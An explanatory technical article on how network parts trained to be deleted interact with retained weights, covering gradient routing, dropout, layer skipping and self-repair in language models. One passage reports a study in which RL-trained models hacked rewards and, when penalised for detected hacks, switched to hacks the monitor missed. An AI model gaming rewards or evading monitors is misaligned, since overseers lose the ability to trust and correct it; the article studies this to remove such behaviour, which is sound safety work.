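# Co-adaptation between the weights a network keeps and the parts discarded at deployment

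## What is kept, what is discarded, and how the two can depend on each other

Some neural networks are trained with a part that their developers plan to delete before deployment. It may be a group of neurons reserved for dangerous knowledge, a small add-on module that learns an unwanted behavior, or an extra output branch that speeds up learning. The deleted part is the *discarded component*, and the parameters that stay are the *retained weights*. Because the two are trained together, deletion can go wrong in opposite ways. The retained weights may work badly alone, or they may have learned what the developer wanted to remove. *Co-adaptation* means that parts trained together work properly only when combined.

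### How a network computes and learns

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and its adjustable numbers are called weights, or parameters. In the *forward pass*, the network takes an input, such as a stretch of text, and computes an output, such as a score for every possible next word. A *loss* function measures how far that output is from the right answer as a single number. The *backward pass* works back from the loss to compute the *gradient*, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. A gradient update then moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Training repeats this over many examples.

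A developer can intervene in the forward pass or the backward pass separately. Switching a component off in the forward pass changes what the network computes. Blocking a weight's gradient in the backward pass stops the current example from changing that weight but doesn't affect the computation for that example. Gradient routing works in the backward pass, choosing which parameters each training example's gradient may update. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) leaves the forward pass unchanged. A component can therefore still influence weights with which it shares no updates, because its output affects the loss used to compute their gradients.

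Most of the language models in question are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer's internal state, the *residual stream*, as a running sum. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and an *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) block, which transforms each position separately. Each head and MLP block takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. Ignoring a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the final state is the encoded input plus the outputs of all the heads and MLP blocks. The MLP block's output is itself a sum, in which each *neuron* contributes its current value times a fixed list of weights. Deleting a head or a neuron therefore removes one term from a sum, but it can also change the remaining terms, because later components take the output of earlier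 ones as input.

An *adapter* is a small set of new weights added to a trained model. Developers usually freeze the model's own weights. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) attach two adapters to each MLP block of a frozen language model and delete one of them at the end.

### Why train a part in order to delete it

One reason to discard part of a network is that it holds knowledge only some users should have. For example, vaccine makers and weapon makers need some of the same knowledge about viruses. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) treats a separate model for each group of users, with the sensitive text filtered out of its training data, as the gold standard, but far too expensive for the largest models. Its method gives each sensitive domain its own module inside one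 model and switches off the modules a user has no clearance for. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) stresses another weakness of filtering, which is that somebody has to label the data, and a classifier that uses little enough compute to run over a whole training corpus lets harmful documents through and throws useful ones out. In *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025), the unwanted knowledge is text that a model has memorised word for word, which creates privacy and copyright problems.

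Ward and colleagues want to remove reward hacking, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning collects reward without doing the task. When they penalised the hacks an automatic monitor caught, their models took up hacks the monitor did not catch. So they leave the reward unchanged and steer what the model learns from flagged attempts into the adapter they will delete.

Some discarded parts are only training aids. In *Action Shaping*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a second output layer to a reinforcement-learning agent during training and drop it at deployment. Nothing in that layer is objectionable, so a developer who drops it would be glad if the retained weights had learned to do all of its work. A developer who deletes a virology module, by contrast, hopes that the retained weights have learned none of what the module does.

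### Reliance, compensation and duplication

Research on removal usually divides examples into *retain data*, on which the deployed model should do well, and *forget data*, which show what it should lack. *Ablation* means switching off a component by replacing its output with zero or a stand-in value, such as its average output or its output on unrelated text. Deletion is permanent ablation to zero.

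*Reliance* means that the retained weights perform wanted tasks worse once the component is gone. The *removal cost* measures this as the full network's performance on wanted tasks minus its performance after deletion, or the reverse if the score is a loss. Chen and colleagues use the term for an agent's total reward with the extra layer minus its total reward without it, on the same set of random seeds. A removal cost can arise in two ways. The component may contain something useful. Ward and colleagues explain some of their weaker scores this way, since ordinary examples updated both adapters and part of the wanted skill may have ended up in the one they deleted. Or the component may contribute nothing of value, but the retained weights have adjusted to its output. Cloud and colleagues train the network very briefly on retain data after deletion to repair the damage, and a removal cost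 measured after such a repair will understate the original reliance.

*Compensation*, or *self-repair*, means that other parts change their output at once when a component goes off, with no further training, and restore some of its effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it through the *logit*, the raw score that a model gives to the correct next word. Because the residual stream is a sum, they can work out how much a head adds to that score by itself, which they call its direct effect. They then replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text and look at how far the score really moves:

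self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit, ablating it changes that effect by about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the difference, and self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

*Duplication* means that the retained weights hold their own copy of what the discarded component does, so deleting the component does not remove the ability. One can detect it by comparing the ability that remains on unwanted tasks after deletion with that of a model that never learned them. Roland and colleagues score a model by the share of a normal training run needed to reach the same loss. On one topic in a collection of children's stories, a model that had never trained on that topic scored 0.65 rather than zero, because stories on other topics teach much of the same language. Their model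 scored 0.61 with the topic's module turned off, so this comparison gives no sign of a copy.

A poor score right after deletion is still weak evidence that the ability is gone, because a model can perform badly on a task while most of its internal mechanism for that task survives. Cloud and colleagues define robust unlearning as the absence of that mechanism, not just bad performance. The *relearning test* therefore retrains a model on the removed material to see how fast the ability returns, compared with a model that never had it. Roland and colleagues retrain each of their larger models on 512 passages of forget data, about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and record the best score it reaches.

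### A worked example

A network with two weights, k and d, is enough to show how the kept and discarded parts can depend on each other. The network predicts k + d, the target is 1, and the loss is the squared error, (1 − k − d)². The developer will keep k and delete d at deployment.

Suppose both weights start at zero and learn at the same rate. The gradient for each is −2(1 − k − d), so they rise together until their sum reaches 1, and settle at 0.5 each. The full network then has zero error. Deleting d lowers the prediction to 0.5 and raises the error to 0.25, which is the removal cost.

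The loss does not favour the even split, since any pair that adds up to 1 gives zero error. The starting point and the learning rates alone determine where on that line training stops. If k learned at half the speed of d, k would end at one third. Chen and colleagues prove that in their agents, too, work can shift between the kept and the dropped output layer along a line of constant loss.

If the developer switches d off on half of the steps, the prediction on those steps is k alone, so k has to reach 1 by itself. On the other steps, d must then add nothing. The only pair with no error in either condition is k = 1, d = 0, so k holds the whole skill and deleting d adds no error. If the developer instead updates only d, k stays at 0 and d climbs to 1, so deleting d brings back the error of 1 that the network had before training.

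To compensate for the loss of d, the network needs another unit. Suppose k = 0 and d = 1, and a later unit takes d as input and outputs max(0, 1 − d). When d is removed, this unit's output rises from 0 to 1, so the prediction does not change. The direct effect falls by 1 and the network's output changes by 0, so self-repair is 0 − (−1) = 1.

| Training or network | k | d | Prediction with d | Prediction without d | Error after deletion |
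|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights updated, d always on | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| d off on half of the steps | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only d updated | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| k = 0, d = 1, with the later unit added | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After deletion, the second and fourth networks behave identically. A developer cannot tell from the finished network alone whether a copy was there all along or a backup took over, and if the deletion was meant to remove an unwanted ability, either one preserves it. Testing the intact network one part at a time does not help much, because removing the backup unit while d is present changes nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines backups in a real model, GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Earlier work had documented eight backups for three heads that move a name into the answer. Ranking the heads by the effect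 of removing each one from the intact model identified the backups with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.94 when the heads were ranked by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed.

The example assumes a backup unit without explaining why training would produce one. Rushing and Nanda regard the reason for self-repair in real models as a mystery.

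Their formula for self-repair can also mislead. Suppose d is 2 and a later unit outputs −d/2, so the prediction is 2 − 1 = 1. Deleting d removes both terms, and the prediction falls to 0. The direct effect has fallen by 2 and the output by only 1, so the formula gives a self-repair of 1, even though the network has recovered nothing. The later unit was a counterweight, already opposing d before the deletion. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) finds this arrangement in a much-studied circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence, where all seven heads that follow its proposed law already act as counterweights in the intact model. A positive self-repair figure should therefore come with a check on what the other parts were doing before the ablation.

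### Why a cure for reliance can produce duplication

In the k + d example, a larger k both reduces the damage from deleting d and leaves more of the skill in the network. Switching d off during training removes the network's reliance on d by forcing k to learn what d had learned. This is ideal for a wanted skill, but for an unwanted one it defeats the purpose of having d.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, made a related point about dropout, which switches off random units during training. A network with enough capacity can guard against dropout by copying the information in one unit to several others, so that the information remains when any one of them is switched off.

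A developer can avoid this problem by treating the two sorts of data differently. *Deployment-configuration training* updates the model with the discarded component switched off, as it will be in use, and can be confined to wanted tasks. Shilov and colleagues set the component to zero on retain data. On forget data, they leave it on and block every update to the retained weights. In the example's table, wanted skills correspond to the second row and unwanted skills to the third. Examples with uncertain labels go through ordinary training with everything on. Roland and colleagues are less strict and let a tunable share of the updates from sensitive data reach the shared weights. A larger share makes the model more competent in the sensitive domain but isolates that domain less well.

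How well the separation holds depends on how accurately the examples are labelled. Suppose d is off on one in a hundred of the steps that teach an unwanted skill, because those examples were mislabelled as harmless. The best solution is still k = 1, d = 0, but k moves towards 1 at a rate roughly proportional to the share of such steps, so a short enough training run may end long before k gets there. That makes a small, fixed amount of contamination tolerable. Ward and colleagues accept it when they train on a fixed set of recorded examples, and use an unfiltered 1% of their unlabelled data for deployment-configuration updates. They warn against accepting it in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own examples. Misbehaviour that earns reward while the component is off becomes more common in later examples, so the contaminated share can grow during training and the retained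 weights can learn the misbehaviour.

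## Training with units randomly switched off

The term co-adaptation comes from work on overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples closely but does poorly on new ones. When a large network is trained on few examples, many settings of its weights fit those examples almost perfectly. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, argued that nearly all of these settings do worse on new data because the units have adjusted to one another on the training data only. Their remedy was *dropout*, which randomly switches units off during training.

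### The dropout procedure

Each time a training example comes up, the procedure draws a new random mask that sets the output of each hidden unit (a unit between the input and output layers) to zero with probability one half. The remaining units make the prediction, and the gradient update changes only the weights used in that prediction.

At test time every unit is on. A unit in the next layer would then receive about twice the input it received in training, so the developer halves all the outgoing weights. Hinton and colleagues also capped the size of each unit's incoming weights, which let them start with a very high learning rate.

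The argument for dropout is that a unit whose neighbours keep changing has to learn something useful in many contexts. It cannot specialise in correcting one neighbour's mistakes, because that neighbour is missing half the time.

Hinton and colleagues first tested dropout on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Their networks had two or three hidden layers of 800 to 2,000 units each and were trained for 3,000 passes through the data. The best published result for a standard network, without tricks such as adding altered copies of the images, was 160 errors on the test set. Dropout on the hidden units reduced this to about 130, and dropping a random 20% of the pixels as well reduced it to about 110.

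These counts are dated, and the comparison was not well controlled. The figure of 160 errors came from an earlier publication, and the new networks differed from the earlier one in other ways besides dropout, including the cap on weights. A closer comparison started from a single pretrained network, which made 118 errors after ordinary fine-tuning (further training) and 92 after fine-tuning with dropout.

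Neither comparison shows that the units had become less dependent on each other. For evidence of that, Hinton and colleagues looked at the patterns the first-layer units respond to. With dropout, the patterns resembled pen strokes; without it, they were hard to interpret. They took this as confirmation, but they judged the patterns by eye. A direct test would delete units from both trained networks and compare how much their performance drops.

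### Is less co-adaptation the reason dropout helps?

The 2012 paper also contains a second explanation. Every mask selects a different smaller network, and all these networks share weights. Running the full network with halved weights approximates averaging their predictions. If the network has one hidden layer of N units and an output layer that produces probabilities, its output is exactly the geometric mean of the predictions of all 2ᴺ smaller networks. Averaging many different predictors tends to reduce error, so dropout could help for this reason alone.

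Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014), in *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles*, penalised dependence between units directly. Ordinary dropout computes the classification loss on the masked network. Bachman et al. computed it only on the intact network, and added a penalty for any difference between its output probabilities and those of a masked copy. The penalty doesn't use the correct labels, so masking affects training only through how much it changes the output.

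Bachman and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 800 units on MNIST from five random starting points. The average error was 1.05% with ordinary dropout and 1.08% with the penalty. They concluded that discouraging co-adaptation is an important part of why dropout works. They also saw the result as rebutting an earlier claim that robustness to noise plays only a minor role.

The result is also evidence against model averaging as an explanation, at least in its usual form. Averaging helps when the predictors differ, but the benefit remained even though this penalty pushes the masked networks towards identical predictions.

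It's less clear that the experiment rules out a third explanation, which is that dropout works as a penalty on large weights. Shen, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Dropout*, go through the derivation for a single linear unit with inputs Iᵢ, weights wᵢ and squared error. Random masking leaves the average prediction at half the full sum and adds variance around it. The expected error is then

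expected dropout error = error of the averaged network + ⅛ Σ wᵢ²Iᵢ²

The last term is an ordinary weight penalty scaled by the inputs. Shen and colleagues say that it simplifies the model but does little against co-adaptation between units in the same layer. However, they were proposing a replacement for standard dropout, and they measured co-adaptation by how strongly the outputs of two units vary together under random masks. This differs from what Hinton and colleagues meant by co-adaptation, since two units can vary together while each is useful alone.

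Bachman and colleagues prove that in logistic regression, a simple classifier with no hidden layer, their penalty on sensitivity to missing units equals the term that dropout adds to the loss. They also cite earlier work showing that, in linear models, a weight penalty approximates this term well. So in the simplest models, penalising sensitivity to missing units is nearly the same as penalising large weights. An experiment that adds one of these penalties cannot show which effect caused an improvement, and for deep networks the question looks unsettled.

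The formula implies that dropout favors spreading a function over many units, which matters for deletion. Suppose n units contribute equally to an average prediction of S. Each must contribute 2S/n when it is on, and the penalty is S²/(2n). The penalty is therefore S²/2 for one unit and a tenth of that for ten. In the k + d example, where only d was switched off, the whole skill moved into k instead.

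### Training for the removal of whole layers

A network trained with parts randomly missing should cope better when a developer permanently deletes some of them. Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) tested this with whole transformer layers in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*. The residual stream lets later layers run even when one is skipped. Their method, LayerDrop, skips each layer with probability 0.2 during training. After training, they delete every other layer. More elaborate ways of choosing which layers to delete gave only marginal gains.

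A 16-layer language model trained with LayerDrop on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text had a test-set perplexity of 18.3 with all its layers, against 18.7 for the same design trained without LayerDrop. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Cut to eight layers with no retraining, the model scored 20.78 on the validation set, and fine-tuning improved that only to 20.56. Fine-tuning would likely have helped more if the surviving layers had still depended heavily on the missing ones, so most of the remaining gap is probably due to lost capacity. Models trained without LayerDrop did poorly when cut, and the shortened LayerDrop models beat models of the same depth trained from scratch.

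Fan and colleagues also removed layers from a 12-layer version of RoBERTa, a model for classifying and comparing sentences. Cut to six layers, it scored 82.9% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, against 82.3% for a six-layer model trained from scratch. With three layers, the cut model scored 78.6% against 78.1% on the same test, but 75.1% against 79.4% on a paraphrase test. These figures are weaker evidence of how much the kept layers relied on the removed ones, because Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the cut models on each task before scoring them.

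Ordinary dropout has since largely disappeared from the training of large language models. These models usually go through their data only once, so there is little risk of overfitting. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that dropout made them worse, even when it was used for only the first 35% of training. Preventing overfitting, the original reason for dropout, does not apply in that setting, but preparing a network to have parts removed is a separate reason to use it.

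Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, returned to skipping whole layers, in models of up to 8.2 billion parameters. Their preferred recipe never skips the first layer, skips later layers more often the deeper they are, and lowers all the rates steadily to zero by the end of training. In the 3.9-billion-parameter model, the last layer was skipped 80% of the time at the start of training. They then ran the trained models with every other layer skipped, without retraining.

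| Parameters | Highest skipping rate in training | Loss, all layers | Loss, every other layer skipped | Removal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 0 | 1.849 | 4.260 | 2.411 |
| 1.8 billion | 0.6 | 1.836 | 2.282 | 0.446 |
| 3.9 billion | 0 | 1.732 | 6.446 | 4.714 |
| 3.9 billion | 0.8 | 1.745 | 2.129 | 0.384 |
| 8.2 billion | 0.99 | 1.663 | 1.991 | 0.328 |

This comparison is the direct test that was missing in 2012, at least for layers. The two 3.9-billion-parameter models perform almost equally well when intact, but removing layers reduces performance about twelve times less in the one trained with skipping. The 8.2-billion-parameter model has no counterpart trained without skipping, so its small loss in performance is harder to attribute to that training.

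Removing layers still hurts performance. With half of its layers gone, the 3.9-billion-parameter model does about as well as an intact model with 503 million parameters (2.110), and clearly worse than the intact 1.8-billion-parameter models. This is a worse result than Fan and colleagues found on their much smaller dataset.

Elhoushi and colleagues also found that the tolerance for missing layers lasts even though training ends with every layer on, so the layers do not quickly become dependent again. The tolerance is specific to the kind of removal practised in training. Models in which only every other layer was ever skipped performed best when layers were removed throughout the network, but the training gave no benefit when all of the last layers were cut off.

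Some developers switch off the specific parts they plan to remove, rather than random ones, during training. In *Nemotron Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) further trained an Nvidia reasoning model with 12 billion parameters so that models of 9 and 6 billion could be sliced out of it. They assigned each training sample to one of the three sizes and used only the parts belonging to that size to process it. All three sizes learned to match the output probabilities of the original model, which was kept frozen. Without any retraining after slicing, the 12-, 9- and 6-billion models averaged 77.41, 75.95 and 70.61 on six tests of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. The original averaged 77.38, and a 9-billion model that Nvidia had compressed separately averaged 75.99.

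Because the sizes share weights, training one can make another worse. The full model scored 72.29 on a 2025 mathematics competition when each size got a third of the samples in the second phase of training, on long texts, and 75.83 when the full model got half. Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Star Elastic*, where they sliced models of 23 and 12 billion parameters from one of 30 billion. On graduate-level science questions, the three models scored 72.10, 69.82 and 57.39, from largest to smallest. Neither project reports how the original model performs when sliced without this training, so it is hard to say how much the training reduced the kept weights' reliance on the discarded parts.

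Some networks tolerate large cuts without being trained with units randomly switched off. In *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic*, Simoncini, Varghese and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of 27 trained image and text models fixed and learned only a ranking of their neurons and attention heads. They scaled down the low-ranked units, measured the loss at 14 depths of cut, and adjusted the ranking to reduce that loss. In one large image model, they could then remove 427 million parameters and half of the computation with a 0.8% drop in classification accuracy.

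Accuracy depended mostly on which units were removed. With 40% of the computation removed from a smaller image model, accuracy was 69.4% using the ranking by Simoncini and colleagues and below 30% using any older method of choosing units. A developer whose discarded component is fixed in advance cannot choose which units to remove. These models are also not a clean example of networks trained with no parts switched off, since layer skipping is a standard part of training large image models, as Elhoushi and colleagues point out.

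### Why this does not help to remove an unwanted ability

Randomly removing parts of a network during training can teach it not to rely on them, but it does so by making the network redundant. Fan and colleagues say they drop groups of weights to induce redundancy between groups. Performance drops little when parts are removed, but this does not show whether the redundancy is duplication or compensation.

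Liu and colleagues used two methods to try to overwrite facts in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. MEND, which converts gradients into changes to the weights, succeeded more often in models trained without dropout than in models trained with it. ReFT, which alters the model's internal representations instead, worked equally well in both. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leaves several independent copies of a fact in the network, so an edit has more to change. They did not locate any copies, and because dropout made no difference with ReFT, other explanations remain possible.

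All of these experiments test whether a network keeps its abilities after a cut, and none tests whether it loses a particular one. Random masks don't distinguish wanted from unwanted skills, unlike the sequence-dependent dropout of Ghosal and colleagues, which ties the mask to the document. If the 3.9-billion-parameter model had learned something dangerous, its training would have spread that knowledge over the layers along with everything else. If a developer then deleted half of the layers to remove it, a loss of only 2.129 would be a bad sign, because it would suggest that the dangerous knowledge had survived too.

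## Switching off parts of ordinary language models

Language models can also keep working after losing a part, even if they weren't trained to tolerate its removal. Researchers discovered this while trying to find out what each part of a trained model does. The usual method is to ablate a component and measure how much worse the model performs. Removing some components that had seemed very important barely affected performance, because other parts of the network compensated.

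### Measuring the response to an ablation

A component can raise the logit of the correct next word by writing towards that word in the residual stream, or by producing something that later components use. Its *direct effect* is only what its own output adds to the logit. Its *total effect* is how much the logit changes when a researcher ablates the component and lets everything after it recompute. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect in most layers of the model they studied. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation should remove the component's own contribution and may also break later components.

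Self-repair is the gap between the two. Suppose a model gives the correct word a logit of 10, and one attention head contributes 2 of that. The numbers below are invented, but each row corresponds to something researchers have found in real models.

| Source of the logit | Before ablation | After ablation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated head | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| A later head that also writes the answer | 0.5 | 1.2 | +0.7 |
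| A later head that pushes the answer down | −1.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Everything else | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Rescaling by the final normalisation layer | 0 | 0.18 | +0.18 |
| Total logit | 10.0 | 9.28 | −0.72 |

The direct effect falls by 2 and the logit by only 0.72, so self-repair is −0.72 − (−2) = 1.28.

The rescaling row reflects the normalisation layer, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size before the transformer turns it into logits. A head whose output aligns with the rest of the stream makes the stream larger. When that head is ablated, the layer divides by a smaller number, so every remaining contribution grows. In the example they grow by 2%, which takes the logit from 9.1 to 9.28. This happens even if no other component changes its output. Rushing and Nanda attribute to normalisation whatever self-repair the later heads and MLP layers do not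 account for.

### Choosing what to put in place of the missing output

Researchers usually switch off a component by replacing its output with zeros (*zero ablation*), its average output over a reference set of inputs (*mean ablation*) or its output on another input drawn at random (*resample ablation*).

The value used to replace a component's output makes a large difference. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, point out that later components may rely on a component's average output as a constant. Setting that output to zero then disrupts the later components even if it carries no information about the current sentence. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation and instead used the average output over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names.

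In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two kinds of damage from ablating a component. Ablation deletes the information in the component's output, and the replacement can also mislead later components, which they call spoofing. To minimize spoofing, they replace the output with the constant that does the least damage. A constant contains no information about the input, so any extra damage from another constant or a random replacement must come from spoofing. They tested the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small on one naming task. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation, so most of the damage measured by the usual methods was spoofing.

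A developer who plans to delete a part should still measure the effect of zero ablation, because the deployed network will undergo it. But that effect may be a poor guide to how much useful information the part contained. Li and Janson's results also suggest that replacing the part with a well-chosen constant could avoid some of the performance loss from removing it, though they did not set out to test this.

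### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small finishes a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names, such as "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer here is Mary. They scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name, which averaged 3.56. They found three attention heads that attend to the right name and copy it to the output, and called them name movers. When they mean-ablated all three at once, the score fell by only 5%.

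They then searched the ablated model for the heads with the largest direct effect on the score, and named the top eight *backup name movers*. In the intact model, four of these heads already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names about equally, and two mostly copied John.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the ablation on its own set of sentences. The score fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

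Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was responsible, since it would have trained GPT-2 to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout or layer skipping. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named player played, and ablated each layer in turn by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. They named this compensation the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

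So dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it may have contributed to it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent might occasionally break a component during training, which would favor networks that can work without it.

Some of the 70% came from weaker suppression rather than from other layers taking over. Late MLP layers tended to push down the model's preferred answer, and did so less once the attention layer that promoted it was gone, like the counterweight in the k + d example. These MLP layers accounted for more of the compensation when the ablated layer was deeper. Self-repair was most regular when McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads of layer 23 out of 32. A straight line through the direct effects then explained 92% of the variation in the compensation, and almost all of that compensation came from the MLP layers, so very little of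 it was replacement.

### Heads that suppress the answer

Attention heads can also counteract earlier layers. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes one such head in GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because it has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This behavior, which the paper calls *copy suppression*, accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

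Copy suppression usually helps the model by making it less overconfident. In the Mary and John sentences, it lowers the logit of the right answer, Mary, because the name movers are copying a name that has already appeared. Without the name movers there is less copying to suppress, so the head lowers Mary's logit less and the logit recovers.

McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and compared the direct effect of every later head before and after. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the total self-repair by attention heads. The backup heads responded in the opposite way, attending more to a name when the name movers were no longer there to copy it. McDougall and colleagues could explain only part of what triggers either response. They also found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia, a family of open research models trained without dropout.

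### Self-repair on ordinary text

The Mary and John sentences and the factual prompts are narrow tests. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the text used to train it, and repeated the measurement on models of other sizes and families. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete, so ablation still made the model's predictions slightly worse.

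The amount of self-repair also varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. It ranged from almost none to more than the head had contributed, in which case the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

Rushing and Nanda were surprised to find repair even for heads in the last layer, which in Pythia-1B have only the final normalisation after them, with no further attention or MLP layer. On the tokens where a head mattered most, its rescaling made up for around 30% of the head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. This figure is rough because the fractions for single tokens were so extreme that they had to cap them at 0 and 100% before averaging. They advise reading the result as a sign that the effect exists.

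They also found that, within the last MLP layer, a few neurons did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in that layer, the most helpful single neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons had been lowering the answer's score, and lowered it less after the head was switched off. Different neurons helped on different text. For one head in a smaller Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

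### Which mechanisms involve a second copy

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes another mechanism, which operates inside a single attention head. A head divides its attention over the positions in a text, and the shares must add up to 1. Suppose it gives shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions that hold the values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If a researcher ablates the score that drew attention to the first position, that share moves to the second, and the output is still 1. Only ablating both scores reduces it to 0. Here the text contains the same information twice, but the network needs only one head to read it.

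| Mechanism | What changes after the ablation | Is there a second copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Backup heads | Other heads write more of the answer | Yes, at least in part |
| Copy suppression | Heads push the answer down less | No |
| Sparse MLP neurons | Many of the main ones oppose the answer less | Mostly no |
| Final normalisation | All remaining contributions grow | No |
| Redistributed attention | A head reads the same information elsewhere | Of the information, not of the head |

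The distinction matters if the deleted part holds an unwanted ability. Rescaling can only enlarge what the remaining parts already produce. When a counterweight stops opposing an answer, its contribution returns to zero, so it doesn't supply the answer either. Backup heads can perform the removed function themselves, so they are the only entry in the table that looks like duplication.

Even so, "backup" may be a misleading name, because on more varied text Rushing and Nanda saw the backup name movers copying names with nothing ablated. They suggest that many components work by *iterative inference*, in which each layer refines an estimate of the answer held in the residual stream. On this account, several heads can do the same job, and the earliest one usually does it. If that head is missing, the signal that the job needs doing stays in the stream, and a later head responds to it. When they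 fed the name movers' input directly into the backups, the backups began to copy names, which supports this explanation.

This would explain how self-repair can arise in a model that never had to cope with missing parts. However, Rushing and Nanda report from informal observation that induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, do not seem to be repaired.

### Is self-repair an artefact of ablation?

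Ablation can put a model into an internal state that no real input would produce. Training never prepared the model for such states, so apparent repair could be an accidental reaction to the intervention. Rushing and Nanda raise this objection themselves, and rescaling illustrates it. When they ablated one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor in the final normalisation layer shrank on 90.66% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. With another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

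*Every Ablation Is a Dose* goes further and argues that self-repair is not a response to damage. It studies four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons account for more than half of the verdict. The experiment turned these neurons' signal down in steps, from full strength through zero to fully reversed, instead of deleting them.

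The later components changed gradually, whereas a spare part that switches on after a failure should do nothing until some point and then start working. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those supported the verdict more as the signal weakened. Straight lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the responses at other strengths fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. Components also tended to respond more strongly when their input weights lined up more closely with what the main neurons write. On this account, deletion reveals a connection that was already active. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response that the study checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure of roughly 30%, but reversing a signal does not necessarily shrink the residual stream the way removing a head does.

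There is independent evidence that later parts of a network oppose earlier ones without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the one before it. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%, so the model learned it. GPT-2 does not show the pattern, so the pattern cannot explain the self-repair in the Mary and John task.

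*Conditional Co-Ablation* gives the best reply to the objection about the backup heads. If these heads were reacting to disturbance in general, any equally large disturbance should activate them. The paper tested this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in the damage they caused and in how far they shifted the output. Removing these sets identified the backups with an average score of only 0.40, against 0.94 for the name movers. Holding the normalisation fixed raised the score for the name movers to 0.98, so rescaling had not produced the result. Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the Mary and John score by 0.57 more than removing the name movers alone, which shows that the change in the backups had been offsetting part of the damage.

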